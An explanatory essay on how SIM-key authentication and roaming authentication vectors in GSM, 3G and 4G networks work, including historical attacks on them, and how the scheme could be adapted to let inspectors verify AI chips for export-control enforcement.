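# SIM-key authentication in mobile networks as a model for verifying AI chips

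## How a device can be checked by someone who does not hold its key

SIM-key authentication lets a mobile network confirm that a phone belongs to an operator's subscriber. The phone's SIM card and the operator that issued it share a secret key that nobody else has. A network abroad can check the card without the key, because the operator sends that network a random number and the answer the right card should return. Operators have used versions of this arrangement since the early 1990s, and few cryptographic systems are as widespread. *Ericsson Mobility Report* (Baburajan, 2026) gives Ericsson's latest estimate of 9.04 billion mobile subscriptions in 2026. There are fewer subscribers than subscriptions because many people have several (Ericsson, 2026).

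A similar problem arises with AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run large AI models. An inspector in a data centre, or a foreign regulator querying the chips over a network, may need to confirm that they are the ones the owner declared, without receiving secrets that could be used to imitate them. An inspector who held such secrets, or anyone who stole them, could make an absent chip appear to be present. A government is also unlikely to give these secrets to a foreign regulator.

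Inspections today rely heavily on labels. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out an on-site procedure for enforcing American export controls in which officials compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the numbers on record. But labels are easy to move. A U.S. Department of Justice press release of March 2026, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, summarises an indictment over servers worth about $2.5 billion. According to the indictment, the accused had already shipped the real machines to China when they put thousands of non-working replicas in storage for inspectors to find. Before a visit by the Department of Commerce, two men allegedly used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers, which they then put on the replicas. One of the accused, the broker Ting-Wei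 Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Another, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

A nonworking replica with a sticker showing the right serial number can pass a visual check, but not a test that requires a working chip with a particular secret inside. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest screening devices by serial number and confirming the result by attestation, in which a powered-on chip uses its own key to compute cryptographic evidence of its identity.

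### Keys, codes and signatures

A *symmetric key* is a secret that two parties share and use in the same calculations. For example, a SIM card and its operator each store the same 128-bit number, called K.

Either party can use a symmetric key to calculate a *message authentication code* (MAC) for a message. This short tag shows who sent the message and that nobody has altered it. If the operator sends "counter = 42" with its tag and an attacker changes the 42 to 43, the tag no longer matches, and the attacker cannot calculate a new one without the key.

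*Key derivation* produces further keys from an existing one by a calculation that nobody can feasibly reverse. From K and the label "session of 5 December", the card and the operator can each calculate the same temporary key, and someone who steals that key learns nothing useful about K. The derivation function in 5G is built on HMAC-SHA-256, a standard MAC algorithm (Mitchell, 2019, *The impact of quantum computing on real-world security*).

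*Challenge and response* uses a MAC to test a device's identity. The checking party sends a new random number, and the device returns a value calculated from that number and its key. Given the challenge 7193, a card with key K returns f(K, 7193), where f is a MAC function. An impostor cannot reuse a recorded answer to an earlier challenge, because the number is new each time.

A *public-key signature* uses two linked keys instead of one shared secret. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Petrie (2025) describes this method in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a proposal for locking AI chips. For instance, a chip could sign the challenge 7193 with a private key that never leaves the chip, and an inspector could check the signature with a public key from an open directory.

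An example with small numbers shows how an inspector can check a chip's signature without being able to sign. Suppose that, in the RSA scheme, the public key is 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message 4, the chip raises 4 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 16. To check the signature, the inspector cubes 16 to get 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the original message. The check uses only the public key, so the chip's maker can publish that key without harm.

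The safety of the 7 depends on the difficulty of splitting 33 into its factors. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and then look for the number which, multiplied by 3, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 20. That number is 7. With 33 this takes a moment. With the numbers of some 600 digits that are common in practice, ordinary computers have no feasible way to do it. (Real systems also scramble the message before signing it, a safeguard that the toy version leaves out.)

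Symmetric cryptography has no separate operation for checking an answer. To check a chip's answer to the challenge 7193, an inspector has to calculate f(K, 7193) and compare. Anyone who can do that for every possible challenge has K or an equivalent, and can therefore answer as the chip would. An inspector with the keys of 10,000 chips could program a laptop to answer correctly for all of them.

### Handing over answers instead of keys

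Mobile operators give the checking party a few answers and keep the key. The key holder picks a random challenge R, calculates the expected response X = f(K, R), and sends the pair (R, X) to the checker. The checker passes R to the device, receives a value Y, and accepts the device if Y equals X. The checker does not need to know K, or even which function f is. If f is a sound MAC function, the pair does not help anyone answer a different challenge, because without K the answers to different challenges look unrelated. An impostor who guesses a 128-bit answer at random has a 1 in 2^128 chance of success.

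Each pair can be used for only one test, because anyone who listened in on the exchange then knows the answer. The checker has to fetch another pair or keep a stock of them.

Challenge-response pairs also have a disadvantage compared with signatures, which would matter more to an arms inspector than to a phone company. An inspector can show a signed challenge to a court or another government, which can check it independently. But an inspector who reports that a chip returned X could have copied X from the pair without testing the chip. The person who runs the test can be convinced by the result, but everyone else has to trust that person's report.

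### SIM, home operator and visited network

When a subscriber travels, authentication involves three parties. *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication* (Basin, Radomirović and colleagues, 2018) describes them as the subscriber (a phone with its SIM), the home network and the serving network. Here, *home operator* means the company that issued the SIM, and *visited network* means the company whose antennas the phone is using. When the subscriber is at home, the same company is both.

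The visited network needs to know whom to bill. *Cheatsheets for Authentication and Key Agreements in 2G, 3G, 4G, and 5G* (Nakarmi, 2021) traces authentication to this business need. The network must be able to show that a subscriber made a call, and must stop impostors from calling at someone else's expense. K never leaves the SIM and one dedicated function in the home operator's core network. The visited network instead receives an *authentication vector*, a one-time package containing a challenge, the means to check the answer and usually some temporary session keys. The two operators may be competitors or based in countries on bad terms, but a corrupt visited network cannot sell K because it never receives a copy.

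The roles carry over to AI chips as follows.

| Mobile roaming | Counterpart for AI chips | What the party holds |
|---|---|---|
| SIM card | AI chip | Its own key |
| Home operator | Key authority | The keys of all the devices in its care |
| Visited network | Inspector | One-time challenges with the means to check the answers, but no long-term key |

The *key authority* might be the chip's manufacturer, a national regulator or a body that several governments set up by treaty. The *inspector* might be a person on site or a foreign regulator's server.

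A visited network can bill the right customer without knowing exactly where the SIM is, but an inspector usually wants to know that the chip is in a particular building. A correct answer shows only that some device with the key calculated it. An owner could fill a rack with dummies, forward each challenge over the internet to the real chip in another country, and relay the reply. An inspector on site could prevent this by disconnecting the rack from outside networks before the test. A remote regulator has to use timing. A signal travels at most about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds of the challenge being sent puts the device that answered within about 300 kilometres of the server that sent it. Avellar and Grunewald rate such delay-based location checks as highly effective, though not impossible to evade, and report a rudimentary working prototype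 for Nvidia's H100 chip.

The vectors must also reach the inspector securely. Basin and colleagues assume, following the 5G standard, that the link between the home operator and the visited network keeps messages secret and intact. An inspection scheme would need a link at least as secure, since a chip owner who obtained the expected responses in advance could load them into a replica.

Another weakness of a symmetric scheme is that the key authority needs its own copy of every key, so whoever breaks into its database can imitate every chip on the list. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that a chip's private key must exist only in the chip's trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the processor, because anyone with a copy could forge results. A public-key scheme can meet this requirement, unlike a symmetric one, and for the strongest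 security the paper recommends generating the key on the chip itself. A foreign regulator may also distrust the authority. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of any verification that relies on features inside the chips.

### Why anyone would prefer symmetric keys

Based on the points so far, signatures look like the better tool for inspectors, and Nvidia's recent AI chips already use public-key attestation. The argument for symmetric keys is that quantum computers threaten them less. An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm (1994) to solve factoring and the related problems behind today's widely used signatures, and so calculate a chip's private key from its public key, just as 7 can be calculated from 33 in the example above. Grover's algorithm (1997)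 weakens symmetric cryptography much less. It cuts the search for a k-bit key from about 2^k steps to about 2^(k/2), which designers can offset with longer keys.

This is a reason to take symmetric schemes seriously, but not enough to choose one. Cryptographers have also developed signatures that are meant to withstand quantum computers, and anyone could still check them.

### The nearest published designs

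As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a SIM-style design for AI chips, in which a key authority would give an inspector one-time challenges and the means to check the chip's answers. Two published proposals contain parts of such a design.

Petrie proposes controlling whether a chip can run by spreading thousands of small circuits across it, each of which blocks some essential operation unless it has recently received a valid licence. The main version checks licences with public-key signatures. Because quantum computers might break those signatures, Petrie suggests adding some circuits that hold 256-bit symmetric keys. Such a circuit generates a random number, and the licensing authority uses the shared key to calculate a code from that number and sends it back. The chip is therefore checking the authority, which reverses the direction of the challenge in a mobile network,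 and no third party checks anything. However, Petrie estimates that tens of thousands of these symmetric circuits would take up less than 1% of a modern chip's area. A SIM-style scheme might need only one, so space on the chip should not be an obstacle.

Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) describes a method that comes closer to the mobile arrangement without using keys. They worry that an owner with laboratory equipment could extract a key from a chip, so they identify the chip by small irregularities from its manufacture. Their program makes the chip's processing units race to increment a shared counter. The order in which the units succeed depends on the chip and on a seed, a number that the checker supplies. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would run the program with many seeds and record the results. Later, a server would send one of those seeds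 and compare the chip's output with the record. The list of seeds and recorded outputs has the same form as a list of challenges and expected responses, so the manufacturer could in principle give part of it to an inspector, although Tee and Happel do not propose this.

They tested the method on 24 Nvidia H200 chips with two seeds and ten runs per seed. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better match of two runs identified it every time. These are good results for a first attempt, but 24 chips is a small sample compared with a large data centre, and they have not yet shown that a fingerprint survives transport or changes of temperature. Each run also takes about 2.9 seconds, and every millisecond that an owner can cut from the calculation lets them move the chip about 150 kilometres further away without delaying the reply. Recorded fingerprints can also run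 out, because the manufacturer fixes the stock of challenges before the chip is sold, whereas an authority that holds K can calculate new ones for as long as the chip is in use.

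## 1991 to 2003: authentication vectors in GSM and 3G

GSM, the second generation of mobile networks, went into service in 1991. Its designers wanted subscribers to be able to use their phones on any foreign network that had a roaming agreement with their home operator. Sending the foreign network a SIM card's key would have been the simplest way to let it check the card, but *GSM Security* (Brookson, 1994) explains that one design aim was to prevent operators from compromising each other's security, whether by accident or because they were competitors. Brookson, of British Telecommunications, was the security rapporteur for the group of operators behind GSM.

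A thief could have used a leaked key for as long as the card stayed in service, and after the subscriber had made a few trips abroad, the home operator could not have told which network had leaked it. Having the visited network forward every answer to the home operator for checking would have protected the key, but each check would have had to wait for messages to travel between countries, and the designers did not want security to delay calls noticeably. So they had the home operator do the calculations in advance and send the results abroad.

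### The GSM triplet

The results are sent as a *triplet*, GSM's version of the authentication vector. It contains a challenge (RAND), the expected response (which GSM calls SRES, for "signed response") and a session key (Kc).

1. The phone sends the visited network its subscriber number, which also identifies the home operator. The visited network asks that operator for triplets.
2. The home operator looks up the SIM key K and picks a random 128-bit RAND. It feeds both into an algorithm called A3, which gives the 32-bit SRES, and into another called A8, which gives the 64-bit Kc.
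3. The home operator sends RAND, SRES and Kc to the visited network, typically with several more triplets for later use.
4. The visited network sends only RAND to the phone. The SIM card runs A3 and A8 with its own copy of K. The phone sends the resulting SRES back and keeps Kc.
5. The visited network compares the SRES from the phone with the one in the triplet. If they match, it accepts the subscriber, and both sides can use Kc to encrypt the radio link.

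Someone who guesses a 32-bit response has a chance of about 1 in 4.3 billion.

Encryption uses a third algorithm, A5, which is built into the phone because it has to be fast. The phone and the visited network must run the same version of A5, so it has to be a common standard. A3 and A8 run only in the SIM card and in the home operator's authentication centre, the database that holds the keys. An operator can therefore choose its own A3 and A8 and keep them secret from its roaming partners.

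### False base stations and reused triplets

In GSM the network checks the phone, but the phone cannot check the network. An attacker can set up a false base station, send a nearby phone any random number, ignore the answer and tell the phone to leave encryption off, which GSM allows. The attacker can then listen to the calls the phone makes.

The designers left this gap because they had set themselves a modest target. As Walker, in *On the Security of 3GPP Networks*, told cryptographers in 2000, GSM needed only to be as secure as fixed telephone lines. The operators of those lines did not use cryptography to protect ordinary customers, so the designers left out protection against someone impersonating part of the network. They also left the links between networks unprotected. 3GPP's *3G security; Security principles and objectives* (2001) lists both problems among the weaknesses that the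 next generation was to correct. (3GPP, the 3rd Generation Partnership Project, is the body that writes the specifications for mobile networks.)

The two problems make each other worse. A GSM SIM card keeps no record of the challenges it has answered, so it will answer an old one again and derive the same Kc. An attacker who intercepts a single triplet on its way between two operators can therefore use it repeatedly to run a false base station with encryption switched on.

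Honest networks may also reuse triplets. According to 3GPP's *Security related network functions*, a visited network should delete a triplet after use or mark it as used, and should ask the home operator for more when it runs out. If a system failure prevents this, it may reuse an old one as many times as its own rules allow. This exception keeps phones working during a fault, at the risk of an occasional fraudulent call. An arms inspector could not accept the risk of reuse, because the chip's owner could easily have recorded the first answer.

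### How researchers cloned SIM cards

Operators were free to choose a good A3 and A8, but most used a ready-made algorithm called COMP128, whose design was secret. *Cryptanalysis of the GSM Identification Algorithm* (Goldberg, 1998), the abstract of a conference talk, describes COMP128 as protecting the key in most of about 80 million GSM phones.

On 13 April 1998 the Smartcard Developer Association announced that researchers had broken the secret GSM authentication algorithm. Marc Briceno, the association's director, had worked with Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, cryptographers at the University of California, Berkeley. According to American Banker's *Smart Cards*, a news report from that month, the association first uncovered the algorithm, and Goldberg and Wagner then found the flaw in a day of trial and error.

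Their attack required a SIM card and a card reader. They sent the card specially chosen challenges and looked for *collisions*, pairs of different challenges that produced the same result. COMP128 had frequent collisions, which revealed information about K. Goldberg said in a message, quoted by Bogk (1998) on a cryptography mailing list, that the attack needed about 175,000 challenges and that the team's card could answer 6.25 per second. At that rate, the attack took a little under eight hours. Anyone with K could then program a second card as a clone of the first.

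The researchers also found that 10 of the session key's 64 bits never changed, so an eavesdropper had about a thousandth as many keys to try.

In principle, a false base station might send the same challenges by radio, without the attacker holding the card. Wagner (1998) called it premature to conclude that this was feasible, since the team had not tried it. The North American GSM Alliance, an industry group, replied that nobody had cloned a GSM handset since the system came on the market. William Barr of the Smart Card Forum, another industry group, pointed out that the damage was confined to a single phone and that cards were cheap to replace.

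Barr's first point also applies to AI chips if each chip has its own key, since an attacker who extracts one key can then imitate only one chip. The second applies less easily. An operator can post a new SIM to a customer, but a company would not want to throw away a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars when its key is compromised.

Wagner blamed the secrecy of the design. He thought the team could not have broken the algorithm so quickly if other cryptographers had been able to examine it beforehand.

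### The 3G vector

The designers of 3G considered public-key methods, but operators already had infrastructure built around shared keys, and many would be running 3G alongside GSM. The designers therefore kept the SIM key, the home operator's database and the practice of sending authentication vectors to visited networks. According to *Quantum Security of the UMTS-AKA Protocol and its Primitives, Milenage and TUAK*, by Frixons, Canard and Ferreira, the scheme assumes that the home operator trusts visited networks to deliver service but not to keep long-term secrets.

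3GPP specified the new scheme in 1999. A 3G vector has five parts: the challenge RAND, the expected response XRES, a cipher key CK, an integrity key IK and a token called AUTN, which lets the SIM card check where the challenge came from. To make a vector, the home operator picks a random 128-bit RAND and takes the next *sequence number* (SQN) from a counter it keeps for that subscriber. It then runs five functions that all use K. The lengths below come from 3GPP's 3G security architecture (2022).

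| Function | Other inputs | Result | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | SQN, RAND, AMF | MAC, 64 bits | Shows the SIM that the home operator made the vector |
| f2 | RAND | XRES, 32 to 128 bits | Lets the visited network check the SIM's answer |
| f3 | RAND | CK, 128 bits | Encrypts the radio link |
| f4 | RAND | IK, 128 bits | Reveals any change to the control messages sent by radio |
| f5 | RAND | AK, 48 bits | Masks the sequence number |

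The AMF, or authentication management field, is a 16-bit field for short instructions. The home operator joins three pieces together to make AUTN:

AUTN = (SQN ⊕ AK) ‖ AMF ‖ MAC

The sign ‖ means that the pieces are joined end to end, giving 48 + 16 + 64 = 128 bits. ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which compares two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Applying it twice with the same mask restores the original number. If the sequence number is 10101 (21 in binary) and the mask AK is 01110, the masked number is 11011. The SIM card, which can calculate AK from K and RAND, combines 11011 with 01110 to recover 10101.

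Without the mask, an eavesdropper who intercepted sequence number 21 in one town and 22 in another might guess that both belonged to the same subscriber.

3GPP reserves eight of the AMF's 16 bits for the operator's own purposes. It suggests using them to tell the card which of several algorithms and keys to use, or to change the limit on how long session keys last. Because the MAC covers the AMF, the visited network can deliver such an instruction but cannot alter it.

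### Why operators may choose their own functions

Only the SIM card and the home operator's authentication centre run f1 to f5. Both belong to the same operator, so, as Mitchell notes, 3GPP leaves the choice of functions to that operator. The visited network only compares RES with XRES, so an operator can replace a weak function by changing its own database and cards, without asking hundreds of roaming partners to change anything.

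The same freedom had led most GSM operators to COMP128, so for 3G, 3GPP commissioned a set of functions that operators could use instead of inventing their own, and this time published the design. Milenage, as the set is called, builds all its functions from one well-studied cipher, now known as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). 3GPP's *Specification of the MILENAGE algorithm set* (2025) records that the work began in August 2000 and that its designers allotted about 60% of the budget to evaluation and 14% to design. The functions had to run in under half a second on a card with an 8-bit processor and 300 bytes of working memory, so the load on an AI chip would be negligible.

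Each operator can also personalise Milenage with its own 128-bit value. The designers made the functions secure even if this value becomes public, so Milenage, unlike COMP128, does not depend on a secret design for its security.

The second standard set is TUAK, which uses a different mathematical core, Keccak. 3GPP's *Specification of the TUAK algorithm set* offers it to any operator that does not want to design its own functions. An operator that installed both sets on its cards could use the AMF to switch to TUAK if someone broke the first set.

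### The SIM card's two checks

When a 3G SIM card receives RAND and AUTN, it calculates AK to unmask the sequence number, then makes two checks before responding.

The card first checks the MAC, a 64-bit code in AUTN. It calculates f1 from its own K, the sequence number, RAND and the AMF, and compares the result with the MAC. If they differ, the card rejects the challenge, and the visited network reports the failure to the home operator.

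Second, the card checks that the sequence number is newer than those it has already accepted. If an attacker replays a genuine recorded RAND and AUTN, the MAC will still be correct, but the card will reject the challenge because its sequence number is old.

The card could have tested freshness by sending its own random challenge, but SIM cards of the time were poor at generating random numbers, as Frixons and colleagues point out. A challenge from the card would also have forced the home operator to reply during every check, because no other operator has K. With a counter, the home operator can prepare its side of the exchange days in advance.

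These checks also hinder attacks like the one on COMP128. Goldberg and Wagner could send a GSM card 175,000 challenges of their choice because it responded to any challenge. A card following the 3G procedure responds only to challenges with a valid MAC, which an attacker cannot compute without K.

The checks let the card confirm that its home operator issued the vector recently, but not which network is now using it, a gap that 4G later closed.

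### A roaming example

Suppose a subscriber of a Portuguese operator lands in Chile and switches on a 3G phone. The home operator's counter for this subscriber is at 20, which is also the highest number the SIM card has accepted. (Real counters are 48 bits long, and a phone that has a temporary identity normally sends that instead of its permanent number.) The table shows what each party has after each step.

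| Step | SIM card in the phone | Visited network in Chile | Home operator in Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The phone asks to attach and sends its subscriber number | K; highest accepted number 20 | The subscriber number, which nobody has yet verified | K; counter at 20; no news of the trip |
| 2. The visited network requests vectors | No change | No change | A claim that the subscriber is in Chile |
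| 3. The home operator makes and sends three vectors, numbered 21 to 23 | No change | Three sets of RAND, XRES, CK, IK and AUTN, but not K or the unmasked numbers | Counter at 23 |
| 4. The visited network sends the first RAND and AUTN to the phone | A challenge of unknown origin | Two unused vectors and one in progress | No change |
| 5. The card unmasks 21, checks the MAC and sees that 21 is higher than 20 | Proof that the home operator made the challenge; highest accepted number 21; RES, CK and IK | No change | No change |
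| 6. The phone returns RES, and the visited network finds that it equals XRES | No change | Proof that a card with K answered; CK and IK for this session | No proof that the card answered |

After step 6, the phone and the visited network use CK to encrypt their traffic and IK to protect their control messages. An eavesdropper on the radio link has seen the subscriber number, RAND, AUTN and RES, but cannot calculate K or the session keys from them.

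In step 1, the phone sends its subscriber number unencrypted when the network has no temporary identity for the phone. 3GPP acknowledges that this breaches confidentiality, and a false base station can exploit it by asking a phone for its number.

As the last row shows, the home operator's only evidence that the card is present is the visited network's report. 3GPP did not change this for ordinary mobile connections until 5G.

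### When the counters disagree

The home operator's counter can stop matching the card's, for instance if the operator's database fails and staff restore an old copy. Suppose the restored counter is at 15 but the card has already accepted 21. The home operator then issues a vector numbered 16, which the card rejects as old even though the MAC is correct.

The card then helps the home operator to catch up. It returns a synchronisation failure with a token called AUTS, which contains the card's own highest number, 21, and a 64-bit MAC. To make the token the card uses two further functions, f1\* for the MAC and f5\* for a mask that hides the number:

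AUTS = (SQN of the card ⊕ f5\*(K, RAND)) ‖ f1\*(K, SQN of the card, RAND, AMF)

For this calculation the card sets the AMF to zero. The visited network cannot read the token, but forwards it to the home operator along with the RAND it sent to the card. The home operator unmasks the number and finds that its next vector would also fail. It checks the MAC, sets its counter to 21 and sends a fresh batch starting at 22. The visited network discards its old vectors for that subscriber and tries again.

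The MAC in AUTS prevents anyone without K, including a dishonest network, from getting the home operator to reset its counter to a made-up number. Without the MAC, an attacker could repeatedly set the counter back, so that the card kept rejecting its own operator's challenges.

This procedure had a flaw that went unnoticed for years. The mask f5\* depends only on K and RAND, so an attacker could replay an old challenge on two different days, and the card would reply each time with its current number under the same mask. Combining the two replies with ⊕ cancels the mask and reveals how the two numbers differ, which leaks information about how much the subscriber used the phone in between. The attacker could also use the replies to trace a subscriber. 3GPP's *Specification of an example algorithm for f5\*\* function for MILENAGE and TUAK* (2025) describes an optional fix that makes the mask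 also depend on the MAC in the token. The MAC changes whenever the card's number does, so the mask changes too.

### Sending vectors in batches

The home operator in the example sent three vectors, although the visited network needed only one. It can calculate vectors on request or take them from a stock prepared earlier. The visited network uses the vectors in order, each for one authentication. It may resend a challenge if the phone does not respond, but must stop as soon as it receives an answer.

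A visited network that has a few unused vectors can keep authenticating the phone while the home operator is offline. It can also keep using the session keys from the last successful check, since a phone that protects its messages with the right IK shows that it is still the same phone. An inspector could likewise take a batch of vectors to a data centre and test chips there without a connection to the key authority.

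Batches complicate the sequence-number check because a 3G phone may deal with two parts of a visited network, one for calls and one for data, each with its own batch. Suppose the calls part holds numbers 21 to 23 and the data part holds 24 to 26. If the data batch is used first, a card that accepts only rising numbers will reject all three vectors in the calls batch. 3GPP therefore suggests that the card keep a list of 32 numbers instead of one. The last five bits of each sequence number determine which entry on the list to use, and the card compares the rest of the number only with that entry. The two batches use different entries, so they can be used in any order relative to each other.

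The drawback of this flexibility is that a vector can stay valid for a long time. The home operator can cancel the subscriber's registration abroad, but it has to rely on the visited network to delete any vectors that network still holds. An unused vector stops working only when the card accepts a later number in the same place on its list, or when the vector's number falls too far behind the latest one the card has accepted in any place.

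That second limit is optional, and operators can set it in units of time. If the home operator's counter advances once a second, a limit of 86,400 makes the card reject any vector issued a day or more before the newest one it has accepted. The card does not use a clock, so it measures a vector's age against the last number it accepted. If a subscriber leaves a phone in a drawer for a month, a vector issued just after the phone was last used will still work when the phone is next turned on. The same would be true of an AI chip that had spent the month in a warehouse.

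The home operator therefore has to trust the visited network with each vector in the batch until the card has moved past it. A dishonest network could save unused vectors or give them to someone else.

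## 2003 to 2016: dishonest visited networks and vectors tied to a named verifier

A 3G vector contains nothing that identifies the network that requested it. Zhang (2003), in *Provably-Secure Enhancement on 3GPP Authentication and Key Agreement Protocol*, and Zhang and Fang (2005), in *Security analysis and enhancements of 3GPP authentication and key agreement protocol*, showed that if one network is dishonest or hacked, someone who takes vectors from it can use them to impersonate any other network.

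Suppose the Portuguese subscriber in the example above leaves Chile for Spain after using vector 21. The Chilean network still has vectors 22 and 23. A criminal who has broken into that network copies them, sets up a false base station in Madrid and broadcasts the name of a Spanish operator. When the subscriber switches the phone on, the false station sends it the RAND and AUTN from vector 22. The card accepts the challenge because the MAC, which the home operator calculated, is correct and 22 is higher than 21. The criminal also has the CK and IK from the vector, so the phone encrypts its calls with keys the criminal knows.

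The vector has passed every check that 3G added to GSM. Connecting to a real Spanish network first would not necessarily help. That network would use vector 24, but a card with the 32-number list that 3GPP suggests would normally still accept vector 22, because the two numbers belong to different places on the list.

The thief can use each vector only once but may be able to get more, because the home operator has no obvious reason to refuse the Chilean network's requests while the thief controls it. *Component-Based Formal Analysis of 5G-AKA* (Cremers and Dehnel-Wild, 2019) describes the older practice as forwarding up to five irrevocable vectors at a time.

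Zhang and Fang also described an attack that needs no stolen vectors. A false base station near the phone relays the phone's messages to a genuine network somewhere else. The distant network requests a vector as usual, the card answers, and the phone's traffic then passes through a network the subscriber did not choose. The attacker does not learn the session keys. But as the IETF, an internet standards body, explains in RFC 9048 (2021), the attacker can exploit differences in policy between networks, for instance by routing traffic through one that does not require encryption.

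Zhang's repair was a new protocol called AP-AKA, which includes the visited network's identifier in the data that the card authenticates. A vector issued for the Chilean network then fails if someone uses it under a Spanish network's name. AP-AKA also removes the counters that the card and the home operator have to keep synchronized, which Zhang and Fang saw as a considerable practical difficulty. Mobile operators did not adopt AP-AKA, but 4G included a narrower version of its method of tying vectors to a named network.

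### Access to the signalling system

This may not have been a flaw. The IETF points out that nobody has published an attack that breaks the protocol's main guarantees under the trust model its designers assumed, in which visited networks were honest and only operators could send requests to other operators.

The second assumption has become harder to defend. Operators of 3G networks send each other requests through a signalling system called SS7. According to *SS7*, a briefing by the GSMA, the operators' own association, the system has neither authentication nor encryption. 4G networks use a newer protocol, Diameter, but ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, found that it followed the same design principles and was also vulnerable.

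Requests for vectors travel through these systems, so an outsider with access can pose as a visited network and ask for a subscriber's vectors. A home operator that does not check who is asking will supply them. The outsider then has what Zhang's attacker has, without first breaking into a network.

Recent investigations show that people abuse this access. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, began the investigation behind *Bad Connection* (2026) in late 2024, after unusual events in signalling firewall logs pointed to coordinated tracking of phones' locations. The group also found that the industry had failed to implement Diameter's latest security features.

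The security company Enea found that a previously unknown group, SilentAir, had used compromised equipment inside Asian operators to intercept selected subscribers' texts, including login codes (Daws, *Enea identifies SilentAir spying on Asian mobile operators*, 2026). Most of the targets were Taiwanese subscribers (Kovacs, *SilentAir Hackers Intercept Calls, SMS From Inside Mobile Networks*, 2026). These cases concern locations and messages, but an operator compromised in this way is the kind of corrupted visited network Zhang had in mind.

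### How 4G ties the session key to a network

In 4G, the home operator no longer sends CK and IK abroad. It uses them to derive a new 256-bit session key, called KASME, and sends that instead. 3GPP's 4G security standard makes the visited network's identity one of the inputs:

KASME = KDF(CK ‖ IK, network identity, SQN ⊕ AK)

KDF is a key derivation function, and the network identity consists of a country code and a network code. The identity begins with 730 for a Chilean network and 214 for a Spanish one. The phone derives KASME itself, using the identity broadcast by the network it is connected to.

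If the criminal in Madrid tries the same attack with a 4G vector, the card still accepts the challenge and the phone returns the correct response. But the phone then derives a key for a network whose code begins with 214, while the criminal has a key for one whose code begins with 730. The keys differ, so the criminal cannot read the phone's encrypted messages or produce messages that the phone accepts.

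The repair would fail if the criminal could get CK and IK, since anyone with those keys can calculate KASME for any network. The home operator therefore must never release the CK and IK of a 4G vector, and it marks every such vector by setting one bit of the AMF, the separation bit, to 1. A 4G phone rejects any vector in which this bit is 0. An attacker cannot change the bit because the MAC covers the AMF.

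3GPP also recommends that a 4G network fetch only one vector at a time, and forbids it from passing unused vectors to another operator's network. A home operator needs to know which network will use a vector, so it is less able to prepare vectors in advance. An authority that issued vectors for AI chips would likewise have to prepare a separate batch for each inspector.

The binding works only if the home operator verifies that whoever requests a vector is entitled to the identity in the request. Otherwise, an intruder in Chile could request vectors in the name of a Spanish operator. 3GPP's standard requires this check but doesn't specify how to do it.

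Keys leaked by a corrupted network can still be used under that network's own name. The criminal in Madrid could broadcast the Chilean network's name, and the keys would match. The IETF concludes that no extension can prevent this in a related protocol that binds keys to network names in a similar way. It says the binding still limits an attacker's choices and makes it easier to identify the network that leaked the keys.

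Older network generations are another weakness. Citizen Lab notes that roaming devices often register on 3G and 4G at the same time, and 3G vectors are still as easy to misuse as before.

A hostile visited network can repeatedly request vectors for one subscriber. Each request advances the counter, and the IETF warns that the counter could eventually reach its limit and leave the card unusable. It recommends that home operators detect and limit excessive requests. A key authority would need similar limits, or a hostile inspector might make an expensive chip permanently untestable.

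The identity's place in the vector would also matter for AI chips. In 4G, the network's identity affects only the session key, and RAND, AUTN and XRES don't depend on it. This is good enough for a phone, which starts using the session key immediately. But an inspector who only wants to know whether a chip is present may never open an encrypted session. Inspector B could then use a vector issued to inspector A, and the chip would answer as usual. To prevent this, a chip scheme would have to include the inspector's identity when calculating the MAC, the response or both.

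### Vectors matched to the wrong subscriber

An honest visited network can also be wrong about whom it is checking. In 2012 Joe-Kai Tsay and Stig Mjølsnes reported a flaw of this kind in 3G and 4G, which they found while using CryptoVerif, a program that helps construct security proofs. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild classify the flaw as *session confusion*.

The flaw arises because the home operator's reply does not have to repeat the number of the subscriber the vectors belong to. Suppose an attacker with a valid SIM card asks a visited network for service twice, once under the attacker's own number and once under a victim's. The visited network sends the home operator two requests, and if the replies get swapped, it stores the attacker's vector under the victim's number. When it sends the challenge from that vector, the attacker's card answers correctly and the network accepts the attacker as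 the victim. The attacker can then use services at the victim's expense without knowing the victim's key.

Binding the vector to the visited network does not help, because both vectors are for the same network. The home operator must also name the subscriber in its reply, in a form that nobody can alter in transit. An inspection scheme would need the same precaution. Otherwise, an owner with one real chip and one replica might get the inspector to test the real chip twice and record the second result under the replica's serial number.

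### What a visited network can learn

These attacks do not show whether a dishonest visited network can work out K from the vectors it receives, which is the question that matters most to a key holder. *A Cryptographic Analysis of UMTS/LTE AKA* (Alt, Fouque, Macario-Rat and colleagues, 2016) gave the first complete proof that the network cannot, provided the functions that generate the vectors are sound.

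They define two properties for the case in which the visited network itself is the attacker. Each takes the form of a game.

A protocol has *state-confidentiality* if an attacker has only a negligible chance of correctly guessing one of four secret values for a card it has not broken into: the SIM key, the operator's own key (which the operator uses to personalise its functions), the card's counter or the home operator's counter for that card. Before choosing a target card and guessing, the attacker may request vectors from home operators, send cards any messages it likes and obtain the keys of other subscribers' cards.

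*Soundness* means that a visited network cannot use its authority more times than the home operator has authorised. An attacker that receives ten vectors, for example, breaks soundness if it can make cards accept eleven challenges.

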